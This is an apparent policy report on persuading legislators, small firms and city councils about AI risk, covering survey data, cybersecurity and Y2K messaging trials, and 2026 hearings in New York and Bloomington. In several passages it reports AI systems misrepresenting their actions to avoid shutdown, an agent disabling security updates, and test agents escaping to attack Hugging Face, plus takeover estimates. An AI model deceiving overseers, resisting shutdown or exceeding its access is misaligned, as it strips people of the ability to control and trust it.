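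In Illinois, a small change to a law on AI in hiring drew Republican opposition. The legislature passed the original law in 2019 with support from both parties. It required employers to tell applicants if AI would review their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, an amendment required employers that relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report applicants' race and ethnicity. It carried no penalty, but a group of Republicans voted against it. The amendment addressed racial bias rather than privacy, and employers now had to file a report as well as notify applicants.

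Legislators' views of AI also depended on what it would be used for. The table shows the share of legislators in each party who thought the risks of each use outweighed the benefits.

| Use of AI | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised recommendations, such as on social media | 53% | 48% |
| Self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |
| Automation of work | 30% | 18% |
| Policing | 51% | 18% |
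| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

The parties largely agree about social media and cars, but their views on policing and weapons follow older disagreements. A speaker who illustrates loss of control with a military drone may therefore fail to persuade Republicans who would have accepted the same argument about an AI billing agent. There were only 129 replies, so the smaller gaps in the table could be due to chance.

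Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for attaching a new issue to whichever policy area has the most favourable politics. In 2022, Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which helped keep it out of the usual argument about crime. A speaker in Alder Creek could likewise present the approval rule as part of running a reliable water service. This approach helps less with a ban on superintelligence, which would have to regulate private companies whichever policy area it was attached to.

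Agreement may also last only while the proposals are mild. Republicans may accept a rule requiring employers to notify people about AI because it makes using AI seem acceptable and may prevent tougher laws. Democrats may accept it as a first step towards those laws. Jacobson and colleagues call this a "pseudo-consensus". Even if nearly all legislators say AI needs careful management, they could still divide along party lines over requiring developers to prove their systems safe.

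The early cooperation of 2019 to 2022 has begun to end as developers coordinate their lobbying more and the parties' positions harden. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found that younger, wealthier, Democratic-leaning states were leading on AI legislation and conservative states were far less active. The Schiffs found in 2021 that legislators in states without AI laws were more likely to engage with their emails. If that is still true, some conservative legislatures may be more willing to listen than their record suggests.

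### Choosing a messenger

Jacobson and colleagues asked legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI. Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did, and were more interested in hearing from the public. Democrats gave more weight to the federal government, international bodies and academics. A campaign that relies on a United Nations statement or on a company's chief executive may therefore start at a disadvantage with one party.

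Academics were the most promising choice for both parties on specific questions. Democrats and Republicans both ranked them second on average on AI's ethical and social effects, and third on security and economic competition. Two Colorado debates fit this pattern. In 2021, insurers and business groups opposed a bill on AI in insurance pricing, civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and no academics testified. It passed on a party-line vote. In 2022, six academics supported a bill pausing purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools, and some Republicans voted for it.

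The academics may not be the reason the 2022 bill passed. It mainly regulated public bodies, a police chiefs' association supported the pause, and only two witnesses testified against the bill. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that became law, so they could not see how often academics testified for bills that failed.

Businesses that stand to lose from AI can win Republican support too. The leading lobbyist for Idaho's bill on pretrial risk assessments represented companies that insure bail bonds. Those companies would lose customers if courts used software to release more defendants without bail. A trade association whose members have lost money to a faulty AI agent might be similarly persuasive on supplier contracts or liability, but it would have less reason to lobby about extinction risk.

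Constituents may also influence legislators more than an interest group's staff do. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment in which a call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In another, lobbyists changed politicians' positions only when they took a member of the politician's staff to dinner instead of meeting at the capitol. Neither study found that policy expertise alone reliably changed legislators' behaviour.

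For a state bill on AI agents, a sensible choice would be to pair a researcher whom both parties already consult with a local official who has dealt with a failure. The researcher could explain how an agent gets access that nobody meant to give it, and the official could describe what it took to fix the problem. ControlAI's list of signatories includes both academics and company heads, so it offers names that each party may respect. But legislators of both parties valued academics most consistently on specific questions. A professor who explains how an agent can misuse a password and then calls for a worldwide ban on superintelligence has moved to the kind of strong regulation that divides the parties.

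## What moves small firms to act on a technical risk

Nobody appears to have run a trial of catastrophic-risk messages on small firms. The message tests described so far used members of the public or officials. Trippenbach and colleagues included jobs among their six themes but did not recruit business owners as such. The nearest evidence comes from warnings about cyber attacks and the year 2000 computer bug. In both cases, owners had to decide whether to spend time or money on a technical danger that few of them could judge for themselves.

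### What an owner can do, and what it affects

Small-business owners can influence AI mostly through their own firms' accounts and contracts. Most of the measures available to them protect the firm but don't change catastrophic risk.

| Action | What the firm gains | Possible effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Choose suppliers with care | Fewer leaks and outages | Slight, unless many buyers demand the same safety evidence |
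| Limit what an AI agent can access | Less damage when the agent goes wrong | None on models that companies train elsewhere |
| Keep backups and a manual procedure | The firm can keep trading | None |
| Check insurance and contracts | The owner knows who pays | Slight, if insurers and suppliers pass demands on to developers |
| Speak through a trade body | Clearer terms and better guidance | Some, if the body asks for safety duties on developers |

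A firm that uses an agent needs a backup the agent can't reach, because otherwise the agent can delete the backup too. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) already advises small firms to keep an independent copy of their data and not to rely on a cloud service's short-lived copies of deleted files, according to ITPro's *NCSC launches new cyber guidance for SMBs as threats continue to rise*.

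Insurance could lead an owner to act whatever they believe about extinction. If an insurer asks at renewal which systems an AI agent can reach, the owner has a financial reason to find out. The owner should also ask the insurer, in writing, whether the policy covers losses caused by an agent doing something nobody told it to do. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard generative AI exclusions, written by the insurance data company Verisk, to general liability policies. But insurers focus on losses they might have to pay for, which would not include human extinction.

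Contracts have a similar limit, because a ten-person firm will usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence for small business* recommends clauses on data protection, notice of breaches and guaranteed uptime. An owner could also ask the supplier to report whenever an agent exceeds its instructions, which would have been useful to the Australian officials who waited 83 days to hear about the Medicare breach. A trade body has a better chance of getting that clause than any of its members.

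### What small firms use and worry about

Small firms have taken up AI quickly, but many use it lightly. The Federation of Small Businesses (FSB), a UK membership body, surveyed 904 owners in November 2025. National Technology News' *FSB says AI fears preventing small businesses from adding £42bn* reports that 55% used AI, up from 20% in 2023. *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, 2026) reports that over half of nearly 700 UK firms used AI in early 2026, compared with about a third in 2025. Most relied on widely available tools such as ChatGPT, and only about one in ten had a system tailored to the business.

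The figure is much lower when a survey asks about regular use. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reports that 21% of 1,320 micro and small UK firms used AI regularly and 6% had made it part of daily work across the business. *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* (Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms, 2026) reports older American data, from a 2024 Federal Reserve survey in which nearly 40% of respondents used AI or planned to. A warning about AI agents that exceed their instructions will therefore reach many owners who have only used a chatbot for tasks like drafting an email.

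In the FSB survey, 92% of owners had concerns about AI, up from 73% in 2023. Caterer Licensee's *Trust Gap Threatens £42bn AI Opportunity, FSB says* lists them: inaccurate answers (54%), security (39%), abuse of intellectual property (39%), lack of transparency about training (38%), legal liability (30%) and uncertainty about how to use AI legally and ethically (27%). In MBIE's government study *AI adoption by New Zealand small and medium-sized businesses* (2025), firms named accuracy, privacy, security and trust. Neither list includes loss of control, although owners may not have been given it as an option.

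The FSB wants its members to use more AI, and estimates that deeper use could add £42 billion a year to the UK economy. Better guidance would encourage 34% of owners to adopt it, according to Caterer Licensee's *Burnham Government's AI Reset Must Build Trust in AI Among Small Firms*. The FSB therefore has good reason to pass on advice about using agents safely, and much less reason to campaign for a halt to AI development.

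One of the FSB's requests does come close to the advocates' concerns. It wants the government to require standard "model cards", in which AI providers would state how they use a business's data and who is responsible when something goes wrong. Developers could also use the cards to state how they tested whether people can shut the model down. The FSB has access to the politicians who might require this. Its policy director, Paul Wilson, gave evidence to MPs in June for the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

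### Loss of control in the official guidance

Official guidance for small firms tends to leave out loss of control. The US Small Business Administration's page on AI begins with the benefits and then covers intellectual property, security, customers' trust and ethics. The SBA also tells owners that the creators of software they have purchased "are responsible for their product's use of AI". An owner could easily take too much comfort from this, given the Zillow director's view that landlords should be responsible for another company's screening tool.

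The Australian guide, which the country's cyber security agency wrote with its New Zealand counterpart and a small-business federation, is more practical. Owners can use its nine-point checklist to check whether they know what data a tool collects, who owns the data and what to do after an incident. The guide recommends watching AI systems for unusual behaviour, which would help an owner notice an agent exceeding its instructions, but it attributes bad outputs to hackers or to the technology's limitations. *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), a one-page list for small businesses that the Australian Cyber Security Centre published in July, covers AI only as a tool for criminals.

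In May 2026, agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The guidance is for government, critical infrastructure and industry rather than small firms, but a shop owner could follow its example of an alignment failure without help. In it, an agent with the goal of keeping a system running disables security updates because they require a restart. The agencies also report that some AI systems have misrepresented their actions to avoid a shutdown. They advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk tasks.

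The NCSC's summary of this document does use the phrase, saying that organisations should make sure their incident plans cover "agentic AI failures, misuse and loss of control", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Here loss of control is something an organisation should plan to recover from, and has no connection with extinction. On 20 August the NCSC issued interim advice after several incidents in which AI models had done things nobody had sanctioned, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. One recommendation was an emergency shutdown that lets an organisation "pull the plug", according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.

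Some of this reaches small firms second-hand. New Business, a magazine for entrepreneurs, reprinted the May summary. The accountants' body ICAEW passed on the later advice in its *Cyber roundup* (2026), noting that the advice applied to small organisations too. Accountants may be better messengers than a security agency, since many owners already pay them for advice.

### Trials of cybersecurity advice

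The largest trial shows that even a well-made offer can achieve little. During the pandemic, the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that tests public policies, offered a free website security scan from the National Cyber Security Centre in a Federation of Small Businesses newsletter that went to more than 85,000 members. Fewer than 1% of businesses signed up, even though the offer came through the owners' own federation and required one clear step.

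The team had written three versions of the offer. "What would happen if your website was attacked?" drew clicks from 1.33% of recipients, "Check the security of your website" from 1.01%, and a line about chinks in the website's armour from 0.69%. The question about consequences drew about three more clicks per 1,000 owners than the plain version, but sign-ups did not differ significantly. The team's interviews suggested that owners did not regard cybercrime as a threat to them. Van der Kleij, a Dutch researcher quoted in Computer Weekly, likewise finds that owners in the Netherlands think they are too small to be at risk.

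Owners responded far better when someone told them about a fault in their own system. In a second trial, the Behavioural Insights Team sent alerts to firms whose scans had found a weakness, and roughly half fixed at least one. Only 115 firms received alerts, all had asked for the scan, and there was no unalerted control group. A study the team cites provides stronger evidence. Researchers scanned websites without asking and wrote to owners whose sites mishandled visitors' data. Of the owners they contacted, 56.6% fixed the problem, compared with 9.2% of a control group.

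That study, *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass and colleagues, 2021), also gives some support to the idea that a trusted sender helps. When a legal research group sent a letter presenting the fault as a breach of the law, 76.3% of owners fixed it. When computer scientists sent an email about privacy, 33.9% did. The two messages differed in sender, medium and argument, so the difference can't be attributed to the sender's reputation alone, and not all the owners were small businesses. But an owner who receives a letter about a fault on a named website and a possible legal problem does not have to decide whether the danger is real.

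The Australian government's behavioural economics team, BETA, tested cyber security advice on 1,186 owners and operators of small and medium firms and measured what they learned and intended to do (*password123*, 2021). A control group saw no advice, and the others saw it as plain text, as an infographic, or as a quiz followed by the infographic. Advice in any format strengthened intentions to update software by 9% and to back up data by 6%. The quiz also seemed to help people tell fake emails from real ones, but otherwise plain text mostly did as well as the more elaborate versions.

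The trial's main outcomes were a test with three emails and people's own reports of what they intended to do, according to its registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Engaging small business in cyber safe practice*. Nobody checked whether the firms made a backup. BETA concluded that advice alone is "insufficient to change behaviour". It also designed a checklist on which owners could write who would do each task and on what day, but the trial didn't test the effect of writing this down separately. In a companion experiment on 4,489 individuals, hearing from a peer or an expert had at most a small effect on intentions to update software and no effect on intentions to use strong passwords.

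Asking employees to take one specific action changed behaviour in small Dutch metalworking firms. The Dutch justice ministry encouraged employees to report suspicious emails with a button. The employees became ten times more likely to report such emails internally and clicked on fewer of the links, according to Innovation Growth Lab's *Reporting fake emails*. The reporting rate can still be low if it started very low, but the button let employees act in a second, at the moment the danger appeared. Training without such a tool may wear off. Innovation Growth Lab's *Enhanced cybersecurity of SMEs* describes another Dutch experiment, in which sending employees a fake phishing email worked in the short term but not in the medium or long term.

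Removing the cost of a product is not enough when owners see no need for it. In a trial described by Innovation Growth Lab, small firms could use an invoicing system free for a year, and some received weekly reminders. Few firms in either group used it much, partly because they did not need it and partly because it launched late. A temporary Dutch scheme covered half the cost of basic security measures, up to €1,250, according to Holland High Tech's *Security News*. A subsidy can help an owner who already wants protection, but an owner who thinks the firm is too small to attack still has to pay the rest.

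Another problem, according to research on disasters, is that the smallest firms have the least spare capacity. Dahlhamer and D'Souza (1997) surveyed businesses in the Memphis and Des Moines areas for *Determinants of Business Disaster Preparedness* and found that larger ones had prepared more. The survey didn't test any messages, so it doesn't show how to persuade small firms.

The UK government continues to rely on a trusted channel and a short list of actions. In November 2025, ministers and the NCSC wrote to small firms and their trade bodies. In the *Ministerial letter on cyber security to small businesses* (2025), they noted that half of small businesses had reported a cyber attack in the previous year. They named two actions, the first of which was to use a free online toolkit. The newsletter trial gives reason to expect that few owners will use it, unless the recent attacks have changed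 their minds about the threat.

### The year 2000 fault

In the late 1990s, American small firms received years of warnings that many older computers might fail in 2000 because they stored only the last two digits of the year and could read 2000 as 1900. The National Federation of Independent Business (NFIB), a trade association, estimated that up to 82% of small businesses might have a problem. In its worst case, 330,000 businesses would fail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Don't Wait for Y2K to Get You*.

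CNNfn's *Y2K bug bites small firms* (1999) cites an NFIB survey showing that by October 1998, 40% of small firms with equipment at risk from the Y2K bug had taken action and another 19% planned to. BankersOnline's *Small Businesses Are Y2K Vulnerable* adds that almost a third had no plans even to assess their risk. Only 5% had not heard of the problem, so ignorance explained only a small part of the inaction. A mid-1998 Wells Fargo survey, cited by Washington State University, had found that half of the small and midsize firms that knew about the bug intended to do nothing.

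The warnings may still have moved many owners. Almost 900,000 small firms took action during 1998, close to half of all those that had acted by then, according to ESJ's *Small Businesses Ignore Y2K at Their Own Peril* (1999). News coverage grew in the same period, but so did pressure from other sources, and there was no group of unwarned firms for comparison.

In 1999 NIST, the US federal standards agency, offered small businesses the kind of help that advocates of checklists recommend. Its *New Kit Helps Small Businesses Get a Jump on Y2K Bug* (1999) announced a kit with a self-assessment checklist and upgraded software, and the agency also ran a free help centre. Nobody seems to have measured what effect the kit or the centre had.

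Late in 1999, Sage Software reported more progress than the NFIB had a year earlier, with 55% of firms saying they had fixed the problem and 38% working on it. Firms were setting aside an average of $16,600, according to Nevada Business' *Small business picture not as dire big business picture not as clear* (1999). But Sage sold business software and surveyed people who made decisions about information technology. A firm with such a person is more likely to have dealt with the problem than one where the owner also does the accounts.

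Few small firms had serious trouble in January 2000, even among those that had waited. Repairs, especially at banks and utilities, may have protected firms that did nothing themselves. Still, many owners will remember Y2K as a false alarm, and they are likely to bring it up when an advocate quotes a worst case about AI.

The fault was also much easier to warn about than superintelligence, because it had a known date, a technician could test for it, and an owner could buy a repair. None of this is true of the risk that AI could end humanity. Yet even with the fault, a large minority of exposed firms did nothing.

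### One firm, two messages

This example is an illustration, not a finding. Okafor Heating is an invented ten-person firm in Alder Creek. Its AI agent books visits, orders parts and sends invoices. In one version of events, the owner receives an extinction message from her trade association:

> AI companies are racing to build systems they may be unable to control. Leading scientists warn that such systems could kill everyone on Earth, so every business has a stake in stopping this race.

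In the other version, the association sends a costed checklist:

| Step | Who and when | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Require approval before the agent pays any bill | Owner, today | 20 minutes |
| Remove its access to payroll and saved passwords | Office manager, by Friday | 1 hour |
| Copy customer records to a drive it cannot reach, and check that they open | Office manager, this month | 2 hours and $120 |
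| Ask the insurer and supplier who pays if it exceeds its instructions | Owner, this month | 40 minutes |
| Print the next day's jobs | Office manager, every evening | 5 minutes a day |

If staff time costs $40 an hour, the first four steps cost $280. Printing the jobs every working day adds about $830 over a 250-day year. That makes the smallest task on the list the most expensive, and it is probably the first one the office will stop doing.

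The extinction message could plausibly make the owner more concerned, and she might sign a petition or mention the subject at the association's next meeting, but it gives her no reason to check the agent's passwords. She might cancel the agent altogether, which would protect the firm but create more paperwork, and would not affect anyone's attempt to build superintelligence.

The owner could use the checklist to reduce the agent's access by Friday. She might also ignore it, as most FSB members ignored the free scan. She would be more likely to act if the supplier told her that this particular agent could open the payroll file. Whether or not she acts, the risk of extinction would stay the same, and she might still have no opinion about it at the end of the month.

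The association could add a one-minute sixth step, asking her to reply "yes" if she wants AI developers to publish tests of whether people can shut their systems down. She could agree simply because she wants to be able to switch off her own agent. The association could show legislators a few thousand such replies as evidence of demand for a reliable off switch, but not of support for banning superintelligence.

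## What councils did after being warned in 2026

The New York City Council is considering a bill that would bar companies from selling or deploying certain AI models in the city unless a human operator could shut them down. The council discussed the bill on 5 October 2026, at a hearing where former employees of AI companies warned of human extinction. A month later, the council in Bloomington, Indiana, voted to ban superintelligence from the city, but the mayor refused to sign the ban.

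### The witnesses in New York

All 51 council members took part in the hearing as a Committee of the Whole, a format the council had not used since 2022. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) describes the testimony of three former AI researchers. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic had made news in September, testified voluntarily and in person. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified remotely under subpoena.

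Coxon told the council that on the current path it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control", and that this could end in extinction. He gave no odds for extinction, so quoting him as predicting the end of humanity overstates what he said. He also told members that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully.

Kokotajlo focused on how a failure could go unnoticed. He said the companies are poor at spotting misaligned AI and getting worse, and that their safety fixes may turn out to be "duct tape that will fall off later". He cited the July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents had reached the open internet during an internal test, and OpenAI took days to find out. According to BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’*, he also rejected the argument that American companies must hurry because of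 China. He said the United States should stop its own companies from risking people's lives even if China might later take the same risk.

Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". He also described trying to stop a deal between Google and the Pentagon. He sent Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures, but Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. In the Penn State email trials, state and federal politicians responded best to first-hand stories like this one. But the story is about a company that ignored an employee, so a council member could remember it well without learning how an AI system might escape control.

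OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sent policy staff to the New York City Council's hearing, where they stressed safety and the everyday benefits of their products. Meta said it was working to make "personal superintelligence" widely accessible, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. Elon Musk's AI company did not attend despite a subpoena, though it said in a letter that it wanted to work with the city. Council Speaker Julie Menin plans to go to court. A township has no realistic chance of questioning an AI company if the largest city in the United States has to sue to get one to attend a hearing.

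Members also heard from Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, who argued instead for addressing the AI harms that already affect New Yorkers (EPIC, 2026). Because members heard both messages on the same day, it is impossible to say which one influenced any particular member.

### The Speaker's demand for a number

Menin asked each company to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". Shane Cahill of Meta replied that he did not have a precise framework in front of him, and Menin called the lack of an answer "troubling at best". Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said "I don't know", according to KSAT, and added that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of those was remotely acceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best". Dwyer repeated that the percentage did not matter and that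 the commitment to safety did.

Menin's question was hard to answer because she named neither an event nor a period. Research on stating probabilities suggests that an estimate means little without them. Turner's one in three was for a takeover, and Coxon's "more likely than not" was for a loss of control. A company could have given a third estimate for a catastrophe that kills a million people, and the council could not have compared the three.

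Dwyer's answer is reasonable when the decision is whether to build a system that might kill everyone. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million deaths on average, so even the lowest of the three figures would be reason enough not to build it. Other decisions depend on the number. A council dividing its money between flood defences and AI safety needs some idea of how likely each disaster is, and a regulator can't tell whether a company is making progress if the company never estimates the risk.

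Dwyer also said companies should not train models unless they can make an "extremely strong case" that they can keep them under human control. This is more useful to a legislator than a percentage, because a legislature could write the standard into law and argue about what counts as a strong case. KSAT did not report whether anyone asked Dwyer if OpenAI's current models meet it.

Menin's remarks before the hearing are better evidence of what she understood. Discussing the shutdown bill with CBS News, she said she wanted to ask the companies how a "kill switch" would work and whether it would be effective. This is the right question, because a law requiring a switch does not guarantee that it will work. The press coverage doesn't mention most of the other 50 members, so there is little evidence of what they learned.

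### The New York bills

The council was considering ten bills. The table draws on Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*, with details from BKReader, and adds how closely each proposal relates to loss of control.

| Proposal | What it would do | Relevance to loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Validation and shutdown | Require outside checks of performance, privacy, bias and safety, and a way for a human to shut the model down, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation | Direct, but only for models on sale or in use in the city |
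| Whistleblowers | Protect employees and some contractors who report a specific threat to public health or safety | Direct, if someone inside a company sees a model evading control |
| Incident reports | Require disclosure of certain safety incidents, in some cases by city agencies within 24 hours | Direct, if an escape from a test counts as an incident |
| Complaints | Let the public report violations and keep 25% of any money the city recovers | Depends on the rule that the company broke |
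| Lawsuits | Let people sue if a company failed to guard against foreseeable misuse | Slight, because the bill concerns misuse by people |
| Deepfakes | Prohibit the generation of deceptive deepfakes | None |
| Jobs | Improve the city's knowledge of how algorithmic tools affect jobs | None |

The validation bill addresses both camps' concerns, since the same outside check would cover bias and safety. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that everyday harms will lead to rules like this. But the bill would not have applied to Kokotajlo's own example, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test and OpenAI had not sold or deployed them in New York. The incident bill comes closer, but much depends on whether it covers tests that a company runs outside the state.

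Ten days before the hearing, *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the council was introducing new AI legislation, so the testimony cannot have inspired the bills. The article quoted Menin as saying that the council was not looking to stifle innovation. Coxon's resignation 17 days before the article and the attack on Hugging Face two months before it could each have influenced the drafting.

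The council had also been regulating AI since at least November 2025, when it passed a package of rules for city agencies, described in New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office* (2025). The chair of its technology committee promised "enforceable standards" in place of voluntary guidelines. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026) records a May 2026 bill for another oversight office to handle consumers' complaints about AI. A version of the complaints proposal therefore existed before the July attack and before Coxon was well known.

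None of the ten bills appears to have reached a vote by early December. In November, according to Common Dreams, the council passed its ban on surveillance pricing, which carries a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation and gives qualifying small businesses a chance to correct a violation before paying. The pricing ban had a head start, so its passage doesn't necessarily mean that the council was more concerned about a harm close to home than about extinction. New York City Council (2026) announced a hearing on that bill on 17 June, so it took about five months to go from hearing to vote. At the same pace, the October bills would come to a vote around March 2027.

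AI bills have to compete with bills like the e-bike measures the council passed in December. CBS News' *NYC Council passes 6 e-bike safety bills* (2026) reports that members approved the first six of 23 bills on e-bikes and mopeds, after 32 deaths in crashes that year and at least nine in battery fires. Supporters could cite those deaths and introduce a man who had broken his leg. Menin also said that the state, rather than the city, would have to require e-bike registration. If the city lacks that power, a court might well question its authority to approve AI models.

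### The same warning in Bloomington, three years apart

Bloomington is a much smaller city whose largest institution is Indiana University. In 2023, council member Dave Rollo first asked his colleagues to warn of extinction. His resolution called for a moratorium on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at all mental tasks, until someone could guarantee its alignment with human values. He withdrew it after an hour's debate, according to B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn*.

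Few people in that debate said the danger was imaginary. About six hours before the meeting, members received an email relaying the university's concern that the resolution might affect its research funding. The head of the local economic development corporation said the city should lead on AI by working with the university's researchers, and a former mayor wrote that he was "not sure this resolution sends a very good message". Council member Steve Volan doubted that the state would listen to Bloomington, especially with the university opposed.

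One member, Jim Sims, asked what it would mean to align a machine with human values when people have been so cruel to each other. Rollo agreed that this would be very difficult. The problem Sims raised would remain even if engineers learned to make AI do exactly what someone intends.

On 10 June 2026 Rollo tried again and won 9–0. The new synopsis repeated, almost word for word, the one in Bloomington Common Council's *Memo from Council Office on Resolution 23-13* (2023). The sponsor, the focus on extinction and the main request were the same, so something other than the message must explain most of the change in the result.

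The council's membership had changed, and none of the four colleagues named in B Square Bulletin's account of the 2023 debate was still on it. Its president was now Isak Asare, who in 2023 co-directed a university programme on cybersecurity and global policy. *Council adopts resolution opposing AGI research without safeguards*, a short Indiana Public Media report, states that Rollo had also contacted the university's computing school beforehand, and it mentions no objection from the university. AI had improved enormously in three years, and Anthropic had talked about a pause only days earlier. The July attack and the September resignations happened later, so they cannot have influenced the council.

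Bloomington Common Council's *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), much like ControlAI's briefings, lists people whose opinion should count. The preamble cites the 2023 extinction statement, Geoffrey Hinton, an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of a 25% chance of catastrophe, and the researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence. It cites nobody who rejects the risk.

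The first figure in the preamble is also wrong. The council says AI training capabilities grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2019 by doubling every 3.43 months. At that rate, a 300,000-fold increase takes just over five years, and seven years would produce a more than 20-million-fold increase. The cited article dates from May 2018, so it could not have covered 2019. It also measured computing power, not capability. The mistake does not affect the argument, but a sceptical state legislator who checked the first footnote would have a reason to stop reading.

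In the resolution, the council asks others to do almost everything. It urges other local governments to help raise awareness, and federal representatives to study the threat, impose a moratorium and seek international agreements. The city's only task was to have the clerk post copies to state and federal politicians. A later news report said the council had directed city officials to analyse the risks, but in the resolution the council asks Congress to do that.

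Bloomington Common Council's *Regular Session Memorandum* (2026) records no amendment to the resolution, which passed 9–0. Later that evening, the same members amended a plan to close Kirkwood Avenue to cars for part of the year, then split 5–4 over it. Residents would notice the street closure, but nobody in Bloomington stood to lose anything from a letter to Congress. The unanimous vote may show that all nine members were convinced, or only that none saw a reason to object.

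### A ban on superintelligence

Rollo next proposed a law, Ordinance 2026-29, which he introduced in October. All seven members present voted for it on 4 November. The ordinance prohibits anyone from distributing or deploying superintelligence in the city. According to WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the city could impose civil penalties or refer violations to the county prosecutor, and the ban was temporary, until the state or federal government acted. Inside INdiana Business' *Bloomington council approves restrictions on hypothetical artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the ordinance as a "preventive public safety measure", which is milder wording than the title of the June resolution.

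Most of what is known about the supporting evidence comes from a hostile article by the conservative site RedState (2026). In a memo to his colleagues, Rollo wrote that the ordinance created no financial liability because it gave the city "complete enforcement discretion". This would have reassured anyone worried about the budget, but it also meant the city could pass the ordinance and never enforce it.

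RedState also reproduces a post by Peter Jensen, whose Safe AI Forever Institute campaigned for the ban. He thanks the AI researcher David Krueger, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, the investment strategist Peter Berezin, and Daniel Kokotajlo for expert testimony. Kokotajlo also testified in New York, so the two councils formed their views partly from the same source.

Rollo's explanation suggests that even a well-read sponsor can easily confuse automated AI training with superintelligence. The ordinance concerned self-improving technology "vastly outperforming any human". He told Indiana Public Media that AI was doing a growing share of the work of training AI, that the share would soon be close to 100%, and that superintelligence would appear at that point. But a company could automate all of its training work and still have a system that fell well short of superintelligence.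 Many specialists worry instead that full automation would speed up progress towards it.

Reports conflict on what the council finally passed. Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere* reports that members removed both the possible fines for users and a rule that 95% of eligible voters would have to agree to repeal the ordinance. RedState reports that the council kept the 95% rule and a requirement that scientists first agree the technology is safe to 99.9999% certainty.

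The disagreement over fines is smaller than it looks. RedState mentions fines of up to $2,500 a day for a continuing violation, and Rollo used the same figure when he talked about fining OpenAI. Rollo also said, "We're not going after the users," and both statements about fines are consistent with a law that fines companies but not users.

One of the two accounts of the repeal rule must be wrong. Indiana Public Media's is more likely to be right, because its reporter interviewed Rollo after the vote and describes what changed, while RedState may have quoted the draft that members received beforehand. Only the ordinance as passed would settle the question. If it kept the rule, repeal would be practically impossible, because at least 95% of those voters would have to take part for the vote to reach the threshold. RedState adds that an Indiana city needs the legislature's express permission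 to hold such a vote.

### The mayor's veto

On 19 November Mayor Kerry Thomson announced that she would not sign the ordinance as written. Under Indiana law, an ordinance counts as vetoed if the mayor neither approves nor vetoes it within ten days, according to WBIW's *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026).

Thomson said the risks of increasingly autonomous AI "deserve serious consideration", and she appears to have signed the June resolution, since the city's copy has a date filled in on the mayor's approval line. But her statement begins with jobs, wages and the city's wish to attract entrepreneurs and researchers. The university and the business groups had raised the same concern in 2023.

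Her main objection was that the ordinance left unclear how the city would identify violations, what authority it had to act on them and what enforcement would require. "Passing a law carries responsibilities beyond stating a principle," she said.

She was especially troubled that the city might need to monitor private digital activity. Indiana Public Media's *Bloomington City Council nixes automated license plate readers* (2026) reports that the council had voted unanimously five weeks earlier to ban automated licence plate readers and third-party surveillance cameras. A council that objects to police recording which cars pass a junction would probably not want them checking which programs residents have open. RedState made a similar point, noting that an officer who saw an app on a business computer could not tell whether the software behind it was superintelligent.

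The privacy objection is weaker if the council did exempt users. A company that had built a superintelligence would probably advertise it, and the city could then write to the company without looking at anyone's laptop. It would still be unclear what counts as superintelligence. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, compared the ordinance to a law against drugs that are "too strong", which leaves everyone asking how strong is too strong. Cate is among those who think AI has already crossed the line, but Rollo disagrees.

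The council could override the veto with a two-thirds vote, or six of its nine members, and seven had voted for the ban. It does not appear to have held an override vote by early December. Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* reports that Thomson had discussed the ordinance with Rollo and looked forward to working on revisions.

### Whether an unenforceable law is worth passing

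Rollo accepts that nobody can enforce his ban today. Its fine of $2,500 a day comes to about $912,500 a year, and he says it would make no difference to OpenAI. He wants "a quilt work of hundreds of cities saying the same thing", so that state and federal lawmakers have to take the subject seriously. He also argues that a local ban could give residents grounds to sue an AI company. If a judge agreed, the law would be much less symbolic than its critics say, but no one has tested the idea.

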